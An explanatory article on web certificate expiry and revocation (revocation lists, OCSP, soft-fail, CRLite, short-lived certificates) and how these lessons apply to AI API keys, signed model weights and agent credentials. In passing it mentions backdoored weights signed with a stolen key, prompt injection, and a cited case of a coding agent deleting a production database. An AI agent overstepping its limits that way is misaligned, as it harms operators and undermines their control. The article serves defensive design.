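# Short-lived credentials and revocation: what web certificates teach about AI signing keys and API access

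## What do expiry and revocation do, and which AI credentials need them?

A digital credential is data that a person or program presents to prove identity or permission. Website certificates are credentials, as are the passwords and tokens that programs send to online services. A credential stops being valid when it expires, on a date its issuer set in advance, or when somebody revokes it by declaring it invalid before that date. The web has moved towards relying on expiry. Website certificates typically lasted one or two years before the issuer Let's Encrypt entered the market with 90-day ones, according to *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. Let's Encrypt now also offers certificates that last less than a week.

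AI developers face a similar choice with the credentials that let a program call a model, the keys that mark a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) as genuine, and the permissions of AI agents that act on their own.

### A browser opens a website

Web certificates depend on pairs of keys. The private key is a long secret number, and the public key is a mathematically linked number that the owner can give to anyone. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature over some data. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the data has changed. Working out the private key from the public one is not feasible, so a valid signature shows that the signer had the private key, but not who the signer was. A browser that connects to example.com and receives a public key still needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to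 example.com and not to someone interfering with the network.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party between two dates. The issuer (on the web, a certificate authority) signs it, and the verifier, here the browser, decides whether to accept it. *How It Works* describes how Let's Encrypt issues a certificate. The website's server first proves that it controls the domain, for example by placing a file at a specified address on the site, which Let's Encrypt checks from several points on the network. The server then sends its public key in a request signed with the private key, which stays on the server. If the signatures are valid, Let's Encrypt returns a certificate.

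When a browser connects, the server sends this certificate and then signs the opening exchange with the private key. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard for secure connections, sets out these steps. The signature is necessary because anybody can copy the public certificate, but only a holder of the private key can sign a new exchange. The browser checks that the name in the certificate matches the site, that today falls between the certificate's two dates, that the server's signature fits the public key, and that the issuer's signature is genuine. For the last check, it needs an issuer it already knows. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that issuers and browser makers have agreed on, call a certificate publicly trusted if its root certificate, the one at the top of the chain of issuers, comes with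 widely available software.

A thief who copies the private key can impersonate the server. The thief still has to direct visitors to the wrong machine, but those visitors will see the right name and a valid certificate.

### A date and a message

APNIC's article shows a real certificate for revoked.potaroo.net, valid from 21 April to 20 July 2026. The issuer's signature covers both dates, so nobody can change them without invalidating it. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard for the certificate format, explains that certificates can be sent over untrusted networks and kept in unsecured storage because a verifier can check the signature and dates by itself. To enforce expiry, the verifier needs a roughly accurate clock but does not need to contact anyone.

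An issuer revokes a certificate because of something it could not have known on the day of issue. Cooper's examples are a change of name, an employee leaving the organisation, and the theft or suspected theft of a private key. Copies of the certificate already on servers and in caches do not change and still show the original end date, so the issuer has to publish notice of the revocation separately, and that notice has to reach each verifier in time. The issuer can publish a revocation list, which is a signed list of revoked certificates that verifiers download, or offer an online status check, in which the verifier queries the issuer about one certificate.

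An issuer may publish a revocation list every hour, day or week, and a verifier may keep using its copy until the next one is due, so it can miss recent revocations. APNIC shows a Let's Encrypt list dated 22 April 2026, with the next update due on 1 May. A browser with that copy could have accepted a certificate for up to nine days after its revocation. Online checks can be much faster, but the issuer has to be reachable whenever a verifier makes one.

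Expiry and revocation differ most clearly when communication breaks down. If a renewed certificate doesn't arrive, the old one expires and locks out the rightful holder along with any thief. A thief can keep using a revoked certificate if the verifier never learns of the revocation, unless the verifier rejects every certificate whose status it can't confirm. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, cites unreliable revocation as a reason for Let's Encrypt's 160-hour certificates, since many browsers and other verifiers may keep accepting a stolen key until a 90-day certificate expires.

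The exposure window is the time from a theft until verifiers stop accepting the stolen credential or key. With revocation, its length depends on how soon somebody notices the theft, reports it, and gets the news to the verifiers. With expiry, the issuer can set an upper limit in advance, but the key itself still works after the certificate expires. If the site's owner doesn't notice the theft and renews with the same key pair, the thief can use the new certificate too, because certificates are public. So expiry shuts out a thief only if the owner changes keys or the issuer stops certifying the stolen one.

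### Hosted models, signed weights and running agents

Most large AI developers run their models on their own servers and let customers' programs call them over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The usual credential is an API key, a fixed secret that the program sends with every request. According to *Authentication*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, customers who use its Claude models can choose a key lifetime of 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days, 30 days, a custom period or "Never", and can disable or delete a key. The provider both issues and verifies the key, so it can revoke one without notifying anyone outside the company. But an API key is weaker than a certificate in one respect, because the customer sends the secret itself, whereas a web server keeps its secret and sends signatures. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures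 for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, note that anyone who has such a key can use it and that the receiving server cannot tell the intended program from a compromised one. A thief can therefore use the model at the owner's expense, with whatever access the key carries.

The slow part is usually discovering that a key has leaked. Anthropic has automated this for one common accident, publishing a key in a public code repository. GitHub, the code-hosting site, scans public repositories for Claude keys and reports any it finds to Anthropic, which deactivates them. Providers can also replace fixed keys with access tokens, which are temporary credentials that expire on their own. How easily a provider can revoke a token depends on who checks it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out that revocation becomes extremely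 hard or even impossible if the receiving server can validate a token entirely offline. The provider then has the same problem as a certificate authority, which relies on others to check whether a certificate has been revoked.

Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Copies pass through websites and company networks where someone could alter them, so a developer may sign the files with a private signing key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) write in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that a successful check establishes that the expected source published the model and that nobody has tampered with it since. A certificate authority may or may not vouch for the developer's key. A program on the downloader's machine runs the check, perhaps only once and years after the signing, and may never contact the developer. Someone who steals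 the signing key gains no model and no access to any service, but can alter a model, for instance by training a hidden behaviour into it, and sign the result so that it passes as the developer's own. Expiry is hard to apply here because signatures the developer made before the theft should stay valid.

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, databases or payment services. Its operator gives it credentials, the services it uses may issue more, and it may pass some of its permissions to other agents. The services are the verifiers, and they generally check credentials when the agent makes a call. Anyone who steals the agent's credentials can do what the agent could do. An operator may also need to stop an agent that is doing damage even though its credentials haven't been stolen. Withdrawal means ending the use of a deployed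 model or agent for any reason.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), a study of revocation among groups of agents, cites a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database. It also argues that systems built for people tolerate delays that are too long for software. If revocation takes a minute, an agent making one request per second can carry out about 60 unauthorised operations, and one making a hundred per second can carry out about 6,000. Some effects need no further request. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has already put a job in a remote queue when the operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. A remote worker can still pick up the job and finish it.

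| Credential or key | Who issues it | Who verifies | When the check happens | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificate and its private key | Certificate authority issues the certificate; the site makes the key | The visitor's browser | When a connection opens | The ability to pose as the site |
| API key for a hosted model | The model's provider | The same provider | At every request | Use of the model at the owner's expense |
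| Signing key for weights | The developer, sometimes with a certificate from an authority | A program on the downloader's machine | On download or loading, perhaps once | The ability to pass off altered weights as the developer's |
| A running agent's credentials | The operator and the services the agent uses | Those services | At each call, but not always when accepted work is completed | Whatever the agent has permission to do |

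The difficulty of revocation depends largely on how closely the issuer and verifier are connected. They are very closely connected for an API key, but less so for signed weights than for web certificates, since a developer may not even know who the verifiers are. The effectiveness of expiry depends more on how often the verifier checks the credential. An end date has no effect between checks, so a one-hour lifetime does a lot for a credential that a server checks at every request but nothing about a file that a downloader checked last year. A model that runs from downloaded weights on its user's own computer may never be checked again.

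### A stolen key and a misbehaving system

The word "revoke" is used for two events that call for different remedies. In the first, an unauthorised person obtains a key. The CA/Browser Forum (2018) defines a private key as compromised if its value has been disclosed to an unauthorised person or such a person has had access to it, regardless of what they do with it. In the second, only the rightful holder has the key, but their system behaves badly.

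The web's rules partly distinguish between stolen keys and misuse by the certificate holder. *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*, a passage of the Forum's requirements, requires an issuer to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that its key was stolen. If the evidence is that the holder misused the certificate or broke the terms of use, the issuer should revoke it within 24 hours and must do so within five days. Neither deadline applies to short-lived certificates.

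Phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to collect passwords, are the web's version of a misbehaving system, and many have valid certificates. Writing for Let's Encrypt, Aas (2015) argued in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that certificate authorities should not be the ones to police them. A basic certificate ties a key to a domain and does not show whether the site is honest. Issuers do not monitor what sites publish, content changes faster than certificates do, and an attacker refused by one issuer can go to another. Aas thought browser warnings would protect people better. Let's Encrypt nevertheless checked new requests against Google's list of dangerous sites until January 2019.

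Only part of this argument transfers to AI. The provider of a hosted model handles every request and every answer, so it can see misconduct that a certificate authority would miss, and it can refuse service at once. A developer who signed weights and put them online can't see how they are used. Aas's main point holds in both cases, though. A dangerous model can have a valid signature, because the signature is only evidence of where the model came from.

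Writing on AI agents tends to list both events together. Surapani and colleagues name these triggers for revocation: a completed or cancelled task, a removed tool, a changed prompt or model, tampering with the agent's memory, a leaked credential, abnormal patterns of calls, and detected prompt injection (text planted in a web page or email that diverts the agent from its instructions). Only the leaked credential is plainly a case of theft. Prompt injection looks like theft because an outsider directs the agent, but the credential never leaves its rightful holder. Replacing the credential would not help, since the agent would use the new one in the same way.

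Expiry alone can end a thief's access but not a misbehaving agent's, because the agent can renew its credential. A thief who has copied one short-lived credential and cannot obtain the next loses access when it expires, even if nobody ever discovers the theft. A misbehaving agent is the legitimate holder, so its software requests and receives new credentials on schedule until a person or monitoring system decides to refuse. The agent then keeps access only until its current credential expires, which is soon if lifetimes are short.

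For each of the three AI cases, the question is whether an expiry date, which the verifier can check without outside information, can stop misuse soon enough to replace a revocation list.

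## Why did revocation lists work badly on the web?

A revocation protects people only if the site's owner requests it, the certificate authority publishes it, and the browser obtains that information and refuses the certificate. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, found failures at all three steps. They analyzed 74 internet-wide scans from between October 2013 and March 2015, which contained about 5.07 million valid website certificates. They also downloaded 2,800 revocation lists every day for six months and ran a suite of 244 tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Browsers have changed a good deal since then, so these results mostly describe the past.

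The scans covered the aftermath of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL software that became public in April 2014. It let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could include the private key. Owners of affected sites needed new keys and had to revoke the old certificates. A month later, only about 13% of them had done so, according to an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues that Liu and colleagues cite. Those revocations still raised the revoked share of all unexpired certificates from a little over 1% to more than 8%. Owners then returned to their earlier revocation habits, although many vulnerable certificates were still in use.

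### Revocation lists

A visitor to a website waits while the browser checks a certificate revocation list (CRL). The browser reads the list's address in the site's certificate, downloads the list, verifies the issuer's signature and the dates on it, and searches it for the certificate's serial number.

How long a browser waits depends on the size of the list. Liu and colleagues found that each entry took up 38 bytes on average. Half of the lists were smaller than 900 bytes, but few certificates pointed to those. The median certificate pointed to a 51 KB list, and the largest list, from Apple, was 76 MB with over 2.6 million entries. An authority can split its revocations among several lists, but GoDaddy had 322 lists and its average certificate still pointed to one larger than 1 MB. Keeping copies could save browsers little downloading, because 95% of the lists expired in less than 24 hours.

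Certificate authorities pay for the bandwidth to deliver revocation lists. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) cites an estimate by the network company Cloudflare that revocations after Heartbleed added $400,000 to one authority's monthly bill. The lists therefore cost most to deliver just after a mass compromise, when browsers most need them. The version of Firefox that Liu and colleagues tested didn't check any lists, and Chrome checked them mostly for extended validation certificates, a minority for which the issuer has examined the holder's identity more closely.

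### Online status checks

Browsers check certificates online using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The certificate authority returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The exchange usually transfers less than 1 KB, but the browser has to contact another server before it can trust the site. Adam Langley of Google reported on his blog ImperialViolet (2012) that a successful check took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average. Mozilla's more recent article *CRLite* reported a median delay of 100 milliseconds.

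The queries also reduce visitors' privacy, because the authority learns from each one which site somebody at a particular internet address is opening. Browsers usually send these queries unencrypted, so anyone along the route can read them too.

The answer may also be old, because certificate authorities can prepare answers in advance and browsers can keep them until a stated date. APNIC reproduces a Let's Encrypt response that was valid for seven days. A browser holding a "good" response like that might not learn of a revocation for a week.

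### Soft-fail

Most browsers have opened a page even when they got no answer about whether its certificate had been revoked, a policy called soft-fail. If a thief has stolen an online shop's private key and controls the wireless network in a café, the thief can block the revocation check, and these browsers will accept the certificate even though the shop has had it revoked.

1. A customer's browser tries to reach the shop, and the thief's machine answers instead.
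2. The thief's machine presents the revoked certificate and signs the exchange with the stolen key. The name, dates and signatures are all correct.
3. The browser sends a status query to the certificate authority. The query has to cross the café's network, where the thief discards it.
4. The browser waits and receives nothing. It cannot distinguish this from an ordinary fault at the authority.
5. The browser accepts the certificate and opens the thief's copy of the shop.

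To impersonate a site with a stolen key, an attacker has to divert the victim's traffic, and an attacker who can do that can often block the revocation check too. Langley concluded that online checking was "worthless because it only works when you don't need it", and said that Google planned to disable it in Chrome.

The alternative is hard-fail, in which the browser rejects any certificate whose status it can't confirm. In an earlier post on ImperialViolet (2011), Langley objected that a fault at one authority would take down large parts of the web. His hypothetical example was Verisign spending six hours rebuilding a corrupted database. Liu and colleagues disagreed. They thought hard-fail would give users a better warning and put commercial pressure on unreliable authorities, and they pointed out that existing delivery networks could distribute the signed answers.

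How much disruption hard-fail would cause depends on how often checks fail. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (Korzhitskii, 2021) reports more than 207 million status requests about revoked certificates in 2020, of which only 0.04% timed out. Let's Encrypt later handled 340 billion requests a month. At that volume, the same failure rate would mean 136 million failed checks a month, each of which could turn into an error page. Timeouts also varied widely between authorities, affecting at least one request for 0.07% of the revoked Let's Encrypt certificates and 13.98% of those from other authorities. Most of these requests came after the certificates had expired, when authorities no longer have to answer, so the 13.98% figure probably overstates the trouble visitors would have had.

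Browser makers mostly chose to keep sites reachable when a revocation check failed. In the 2015 tests, Internet Explorer 11 was the only desktop browser that rejected a site's own certificate outright whenever its revocation status was unavailable. No mobile browser checked revocation at all.

### Stapling and must-staple

With stapling, a website makes the online check for its visitors. Its server periodically queries the authority about the site's certificate, keeps the answer and sends it to each browser along with the certificate. The server can't forge the answer because the authority has signed and dated it. The browser doesn't need a second connection, and the authority doesn't learn who is visiting.

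Stapling works well for an honest server, but a thief's server can leave out the answer. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (Chuat, Abdou and colleagues, 2019) explains that stapling is ineffective unless the browser knows to expect an answer. Otherwise the browser either goes back to an online check, which the thief can block, or does no check. A thief can also attach a "good" answer from before the revocation until that answer expires. Such answers are typically valid for four days, according to Chuat and colleagues.

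Browsers couldn't insist on a stapled answer because too few servers supplied one. In a scan from March 2015, 2.6% of servers did. Some servers attach an answer only from the second connection, and after allowing for this, Liu and colleagues estimated that 6–7% of certificates had at least one server that supported stapling. By February 2023, about 8% of connections in a test version of Firefox had a stapled answer, according to the Chrome Root Program's *SC-63*, a proposal from the Google team that decides which authorities Chrome trusts. Schanck gives 28% for late 2024, but as a share of revocation checks, so it is not directly comparable with the 8% figure.

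To handle a missing answer, an authority can put the must-staple flag in a certificate, which requires browsers to refuse any connection that lacks a valid stapled answer. A thief can't remove the flag without breaking the authority's signature. If the browser obeys the flag, the thief can't exploit soft-fail by blocking the revocation check, but can still use a revoked certificate until the last "good" answer expires.

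In return, the site risks locking out every visitor with such a browser if its server software fails to fetch a fresh answer, or if the authority's service is down for longer than the old answer lasts. Few owners accepted this risk. The Chrome Root Program estimated that 0.0622% of valid certificates had the flag in February 2023, or about one in 1,600. It also argued that wider use would make the web depend on highly reliable status services, which authorities had struggled to provide. Some engineers still think the design was sound. In a 2025 Hacker News discussion, one supporter of stapling blamed poor implementations in web servers.

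### Lists that browser makers push

Browser makers can also collect revocations themselves and send them to browsers in advance. The browser then checks a local copy, which takes almost no time and reveals nothing about the visitor. An attacker on a café's network has no query to block, and would have to keep the browser from updating for days.

Google has done this for Chrome since 2013 with files called CRLSets. Its servers download the authorities' lists and select some of the entries, and Chrome fetches the result. Chromium's own description, *CRLSets*, presents them mainly as a way to block certificates quickly in emergencies. The selection process is not public. In 2015 the file was limited to 250 KB, and Google left out any list with too many entries, as well as revocations made for certain stated reasons.

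Liu and colleagues compared 300 versions of Google's CRLSet with the revocation lists they had downloaded. Of 11,461,935 revoked certificates, only 41,105 had ever been in a CRLSet, which they give as 0.35%. The share was higher for the thousand most popular sites, at 41 of 392 revoked certificates. Of the revocations that Google included, 60% were added within a day of appearing on the certificate authority's list and more than 90% within two days. Google sometimes removed revocations before the certificates expired, a median of 187 days early.

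The 0.35% figure makes Chrome look worse than it was, because many revocations have nothing to do with theft. For example, the certificate authority StartCom made holders of its free certificates revoke an expiring certificate before they could get a replacement, and one of its lists had more than 290,000 entries. Security depends on the share of stolen keys that the file covered, which the study couldn't measure because most revocations came without a reason.

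Google has since paid more attention to stolen keys. Schanck quotes a July 2024 message saying that CRLSets now covered revocations for key compromise and that Chrome should block those certificates within 24 to 48 hours. On 16 October 2024 the file listed 28,669 certificates, and Schanck's survey that day found 28,575 that authorities had revoked for key compromise. The similar totals could be a coincidence, but they suggest that Chrome now receives nearly all revocations labelled this way. The file still covered about 0.3% of all revocations, no better than in 2015.

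Mozilla doesn't think the reasons given for revoking certificates are reliable enough to use. Roughly half of all revocations have no stated reason, some certificate owners may prefer not to admit that a key was stolen, and certificate authorities use the available reasons inconsistently. In Mozilla's view, a browser has to check every revocation because it can't tell which ones are dangerous.

Mozilla began with a much smaller problem. Its list, OneCRL, contains only intermediate certificates, which authorities use to sign the certificates of websites. One entry makes Firefox reject every certificate that the intermediate has signed. According to the personal blog dctelf, the list has grown from 8 entries in 2015 to about 1,600 now, which is still small enough to send in full to every user. A case from 2013 shows the need for such a list. The authority RSA revoked an intermediate behind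 the online store of the security company McAfee, and more than a week later nobody seemed to have noticed the revocation, according to the internet monitoring company Netcraft.

### Fitting every revocation into a few megabytes

Website certificates are a harder case because there are so many. Mozilla counts about three thousand active revocation lists, which total 300 MB and change constantly. *CRLite* (Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, 2017) proposed sending browsers a compressed test instead of the lists. The test correctly identifies whether any known certificate has been revoked.

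The compression requires a list of all the certificates that are still good as well as the revoked ones. Mozilla gets this information from transparency logs, which are public append-only records of certificates. On 31 October 2024, its servers had records of 903 million unexpired certificates, of which authorities had revoked 8.7 million.

The method in Schanck's paper uses two filters. The first flags every revoked certificate but also some good ones. If it wrongly flags one good certificate in 64, it needs around 6 bits for each revoked certificate, or 52 million bits here, and flags about 14 million good certificates. A browser that used this filter alone would block sites with good certificates. Mozilla has the full collection of certificates, so it can run them all through the first filter and find the errors in advance. The second filter then stores one bit for each flagged certificate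 to separate the 8.7 million revoked ones from the 14 million good ones. Together the two filters take up about 75 million bits, or 9.4 MB, and classify every certificate in the collection correctly.

Schanck reduces this further by using the fact that some authorities revoke far more often than others. For *n* certificates of which a share *p* is revoked at random, the smallest possible encoding is about *n* × H(*p*) bits, where

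H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

H is low when nearly all or nearly none of a group is revoked, and highest when half of it is. Splitting the certificates into groups with different revocation rates therefore lowers the total. The minimum was 8.8 MB with all the certificates in one group and 6.3 MB with them grouped by issuer. The file Mozilla produced was 7.0 MB, or about 6.4 bits per revoked certificate, compared with 38 bytes for an average list entry in 2015.

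Mass revocations are difficult for this scheme because they raise *p*. Schanck considers an authority with 180 million certificates that normally adds 0.29 MB to the file. If it had to revoke all 14 million certificates from one week, its contribution would rise to 10.6 MB. Also grouping certificates by expiry date would limit the worst case for such an incident to 2.24 MB. A real mass revocation occurred in 2020, when Let's Encrypt found a bug in its checks. It announced that it would revoke more than 3 million certificates and eventually revoked 1.7 million. In Korzhitskii's sample of certificates expiring that March, this raised the revoked share of Let's Encrypt certificates from 0.35% to 2.40%.

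### The case that revocation can work

Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users with Firefox 137 in 2025. In its article on the change, Mozilla says the common claim that revocation is broken is no longer true. Firefox downloads an average of 300 kB a day for CRLite, through a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and smaller updates every 12 hours. Chrome's daily revocation file at the time was about 600 kB and included some 35,000 of 4 million revocations, or about 1%. As the share of Firefox's checks using CRLite rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

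These results address the old complaints about size, delay and privacy, but coverage is not quite complete. In Schanck's measurements on Firefox Nightly, a test version, CRLite handled about 93% of revocation checks. About 2% came from users who had not downloaded the data, and 5% concerned certificates that the data did not cover. Schanck thinks these were mostly new certificates and ones from private authorities. A log can take up to 24 hours to publish a new certificate, and Firefox can't look up the certificate in CRLite until Mozilla has read the log entry. This gap matters because certificates are most likely to be revoked shortly after issue.

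### Let's Encrypt closes its status service

Let's Encrypt had run an online status service since its launch and added revocation lists in 2022. The CA/Browser Forum then changed its rules so that authorities could stop offering online checks but had to publish lists, except for short-lived certificates. In July 2024, *Intent to End OCSP Service* (Aas, 2024) announced that Let's Encrypt would end its online checks. On 7 May 2025 it stopped putting the service's address in certificates and began refusing requests for the must-staple flag, which very few of its subscribers used. It shut the service down on 6 August, by which time the last 90-day certificates containing the address had expired.

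Let's Encrypt ended its OCSP service mainly to protect privacy. It did not deliberately keep records of who had asked about which site, but Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, noted that it could retain them by accident or a court could compel it to collect them. The other reason was the work of running the service, which at its peak in early 2025 received about 340 billion requests a month, or more than 140,000 a second, and had relied for ten years on donated capacity from the delivery company Akamai. Other authorities have moved more slowly. Google Trust Services postponed the same step to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (*October 2025*, 2025).

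So the web has gone back to revocation lists, except that browser makers now download them and pass on the contents in another form.

### What browsers check now

Chrome relies on CRLSets and generally makes no online checks, though companies can turn them on for their staff. Firefox relies on CRLite, and Mozilla said it would disable online checks from version 142 for domain-validated certificates, the ordinary kind for which the issuer checks only control of the domain. According to APNIC, Safari still makes online checks and accepts stapled answers. Neither helps with Let's Encrypt certificates, because Let's Encrypt no longer runs a status service. Apple also appears to collect the authorities' lists, and participants in the SC-63 discussion understood its policy to imply that it checks for new lists every four hours.

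Geoff Huston, who wrote APNIC's article, ran a small test in April 2026. He obtained a Let's Encrypt certificate, revoked it the same day and confirmed that it was on the authority's revocation list. After 48 hours, current versions of Firefox, Chrome and Safari all still accepted the certificate.

This was only one certificate, and an unusual one. Nobody had stolen its key, so Chrome had no particular reason to include it. Huston also revoked it within four hours of issue, when CRLite is least reliable. Even so, 48 hours should have been enough for a 24-hour logging delay and a 12-hour update, and APNIC does not identify the cause. In the 2025 Hacker News discussion, a commenter attributed a similar miss in Firefox to Mozilla's servers falling behind in reading two of the logs. If that is right, a browser designed to cover every revocation can still miss some when the servers that supply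 its data fall behind.

The permitted delays are long even when everything works. An authority has 24 hours to revoke a certificate after learning that its key was stolen, and SC-63 allows it another 24 to put the revocation on its list. Firefox may then take 12 hours to fetch its next update. A Firefox user could therefore remain unprotected for 60 hours after the theft is reported, plus Mozilla's processing time.

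Software other than browsers is in a weaker position. When Let's Encrypt announced the end of its status service, Aas said websites and their visitors would not be affected but some non-browser software might be. CRLite needs a public log of every certificate and a company that updates every verifier twice a day. A script that calls a model's API, or a program that loads downloaded weights, usually has no company like Mozilla to provide those updates.

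## How does expiry take the place of revocation, and how much exposure remains?

Ronald Rivest argued for an end to revocation lists in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* in 1998, long before browsers stopped downloading them. He reasoned that the verifier bears the loss when it accepts a certificate that is no longer true, so the verifier should decide how recent the evidence has to be. He therefore considered lists published on the issuer's timetable wrong in principle. For example, an electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room may need proof, at most a day old, that a visitor still works for the company. It cannot get that proof if the company publishes its revocation list once a week.

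He also thought the certificate's holder should fetch the evidence. The holder can ask the issuer as easily as the verifier can, and may be able to reuse the answer elsewhere. The verifier can reply that it requires evidence no more than a week old, and keep no record of the request until the holder returns. Since the holder needs something newly signed anyway, a new certificate is the simplest choice. An employee fired yesterday can't get a certificate dated today, but she may still get past a verifier that accepts month-old ones.

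Rivest paraphrases an ordinary certificate as good until its end date unless you hear otherwise. He thought this was of little use because the verifier always has to check whether it has been revoked. A certificate that is good until its end date without exception is much better for the verifier, provided the issuer keeps the period short. Rivest also suggested a compromise with three dates. The issuer guarantees the certificate between the first and second dates. Between the second and third, it is probably still good, but a careful verifier can ask for a newer one. After the third, nobody should accept it.

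Rivest wanted to handle stolen keys separately. The holder would register her key with a bureau that took reports of stolen keys, and would show verifiers a recent "certificate of health" in which the bureau stated that it had received no report about hers. On the web, a short-lived certificate has to deal with stolen keys as well.

### The reply to Rivest

In *A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”*, McDaniel and Rubin (2001) argued that much of Rivest's case against revocation lists depended on the setting he had in mind and not on anything inherent in lists. They analysed three settings, found that lists were the most efficient way to distribute revocations in some of them, and proposed their own list-based scheme, "revocation on demand".

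McDaniel and Rubin also disagreed with Rivest about who runs the risk. As Li and Feigenbaum report in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, McDaniel and Rubin argued that a shopper who sends a card number to an impostor has only limited liability, whereas the merchant stands to lose its reputation. Li and Feigenbaum sided with Rivest. They argued that the theft of the key has already hurt the merchant's reputation before any shopper is cheated, and that a customer of an online bank can lose far more than a card number. Even where an insurer bears the loss, they argued, only the verifier is present when the certificate must be accepted or refused. On efficiency they were closer to McDaniel and Rubin. They thought revocation lists suit a company server that checks large numbers of employees over a fast connection, but not millions of browsers that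 each check a few sites.

Browsers never adopted Rivest's negotiation. A browser accepts any certificate between its start and end dates and doesn't ask for a fresher one, so the end date alone determines how old the evidence can be. Browser makers have regained some of the verifier's control by voting in the CA/Browser Forum on the maximum certificate lifetime.

### Certificates that last four days

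*Towards Short-Lived Certificates*, a 2012 paper by Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, describes how short-lived certificates could work on the web and presents a prototype. A site still buys a year's service, but the certificate authority gives it an address where its server can download certificates that last four days. A program on the server runs daily and fetches a new certificate when the current one is close to expiry. To revoke a site's certificate, the authority stops issuing new ones. Browsers need no changes because they already warn about expired certificates, although some users click through the warning.

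A four-day certificate lifetime matches how long browsers kept an answer from an online status check, on average, according to an earlier study that Topalovic and colleagues cite. A thief who steals the certificate's key therefore gains about as much time from a four-day certificate as from a saved "good" answer, but expiry doesn't depend on a message that the thief can block.

A site that switches to short-lived certificates is still exposed if somebody has already stolen the key to its old one-year certificate, because that certificate works until it expires. Topalovic and colleagues proposed that browsers remember which sites use short-lived certificates and then reject long-lived ones from those sites. They built this into a version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. This method protects only people who have visited the real site since it switched. They also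 wanted to keep Chrome's own revocation list in case a certificate authority itself could no longer be trusted.

### The exemption for short-lived certificates

For years the Forum's rules required every certificate, even a short-lived one, to include an address for revocation information, so some browsers would still check it. In *Short-lived certs*, Markham (2014) presented Mozilla's case for exempting short-lived certificates, arguing that a wrongly issued three-day certificate with no revocation address carries about the same risk as a one-year certificate for which an attacker has saved a "good" status response that lasts three days.

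Markham's comparison assumes that the attacker thinks to save the answer. Two years earlier, *Short Lived Certificates* (Langley, 2012) had replied to a message from Kirk Hall of the security company Trend Micro. Hall argued that thieves of a leaked key would not usually save the answer, and that an online check would correctly tell most visitors about the revocation. But soft-fail lets visitors through if the thief blocks the check. In a later debate, *Short-Lived Certificate Ballot*, another participant objected that the exemption would create the first class of certificates that nobody could revoke. He thought a short lifetime combined with must-staple would achieve nearly the same thing under the existing rules.

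In July 2023, the CA/Browser Forum passed *Ballot SC063v4*, which exempts short-lived certificates from revocation requirements. Certificate authorities voted 28 to 1 for it, and Google, Mozilla and Apple also voted in favour. A certificate that lasts at most ten days need not contain an address for checking revocation, and its issuer may revoke it but doesn't have to. The limit is seven days for certificates issued from 15 March 2026.

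The ballot's proposers chose ten days because the rules already let a revocation list or a status answer stay in use for that long. A browser with a saved list can therefore miss a revocation for almost ten days. If a thief steals the key to a ten-day certificate on the day of issue, the browser will accept the certificate for about as long, without having to download anything. So the exemption doesn't reduce the protection that the rules guarantee. It can still protect users less than frequent revocation checks would, since the same ballot requires authorities to put a revocation on their lists within 24 hours. The Chrome Root Program added in its justification that the major browsers reliably enforce expiry but do not reliably enforce revocation.

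Let's Encrypt's short-lived certificates last 160 hours, eight hours less than the seven-day limit. Sites must request them, and McPherrin writes that Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default. Let's Encrypt requires the short lifetime only for certificates that name an IP address instead of a domain, because IP addresses change hands more often. Ristić (2026), in *Let’s Encrypt’s Six-Day Certificates Generally Available*, expects the main users to be organisations such as banks, whose keys are worth stealing for use in a network attack. He notes that Google Trust Services lets customers choose a certificate's lifetime in days, with a minimum of one.

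The lifetimes of other certificates are also getting shorter, though issuers must still be able to revoke them. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) lowered the maximum validity period from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will lower it to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Apple proposed the change. Twenty-five certificate authorities and all four browser makers that voted supported it, while five authorities abstained and none voted against it.

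### How long a stolen key stays useful

The exposure window under expiry depends on the certificate's validity period, *L*, and the time between renewals, *R*. Suppose that the site makes a new key at each renewal, and that a thief copies the current key once, at a random moment, without anyone noticing.

At the moment of the theft the certificate has some age *a*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *R*. The thief can use it until its end date, so the exposure window is *L* − *a*. The average of *a* is *R*/2, which gives

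mean exposure = *L* − *R*/2.

If a credential lasts for *L* and is renewed every *R*, a stolen copy remains valid for at most *L*, when the theft happens just after renewal, and at least *L* − *R*, when it happens just before the next one.

A 90-day certificate that the site renews on day 60 has a mean exposure of 90 − 30 = 60 days. A 160-hour certificate renewed at hour 80 has a mean exposure of 160 − 40 = 120 hours, or five days, one-twelfth as long. The table adds the Forum's limits, assuming sites renew after two-thirds of the validity period, as in the 90-day case.

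| Validity period | Renewed after | Shortest exposure | Mean exposure | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
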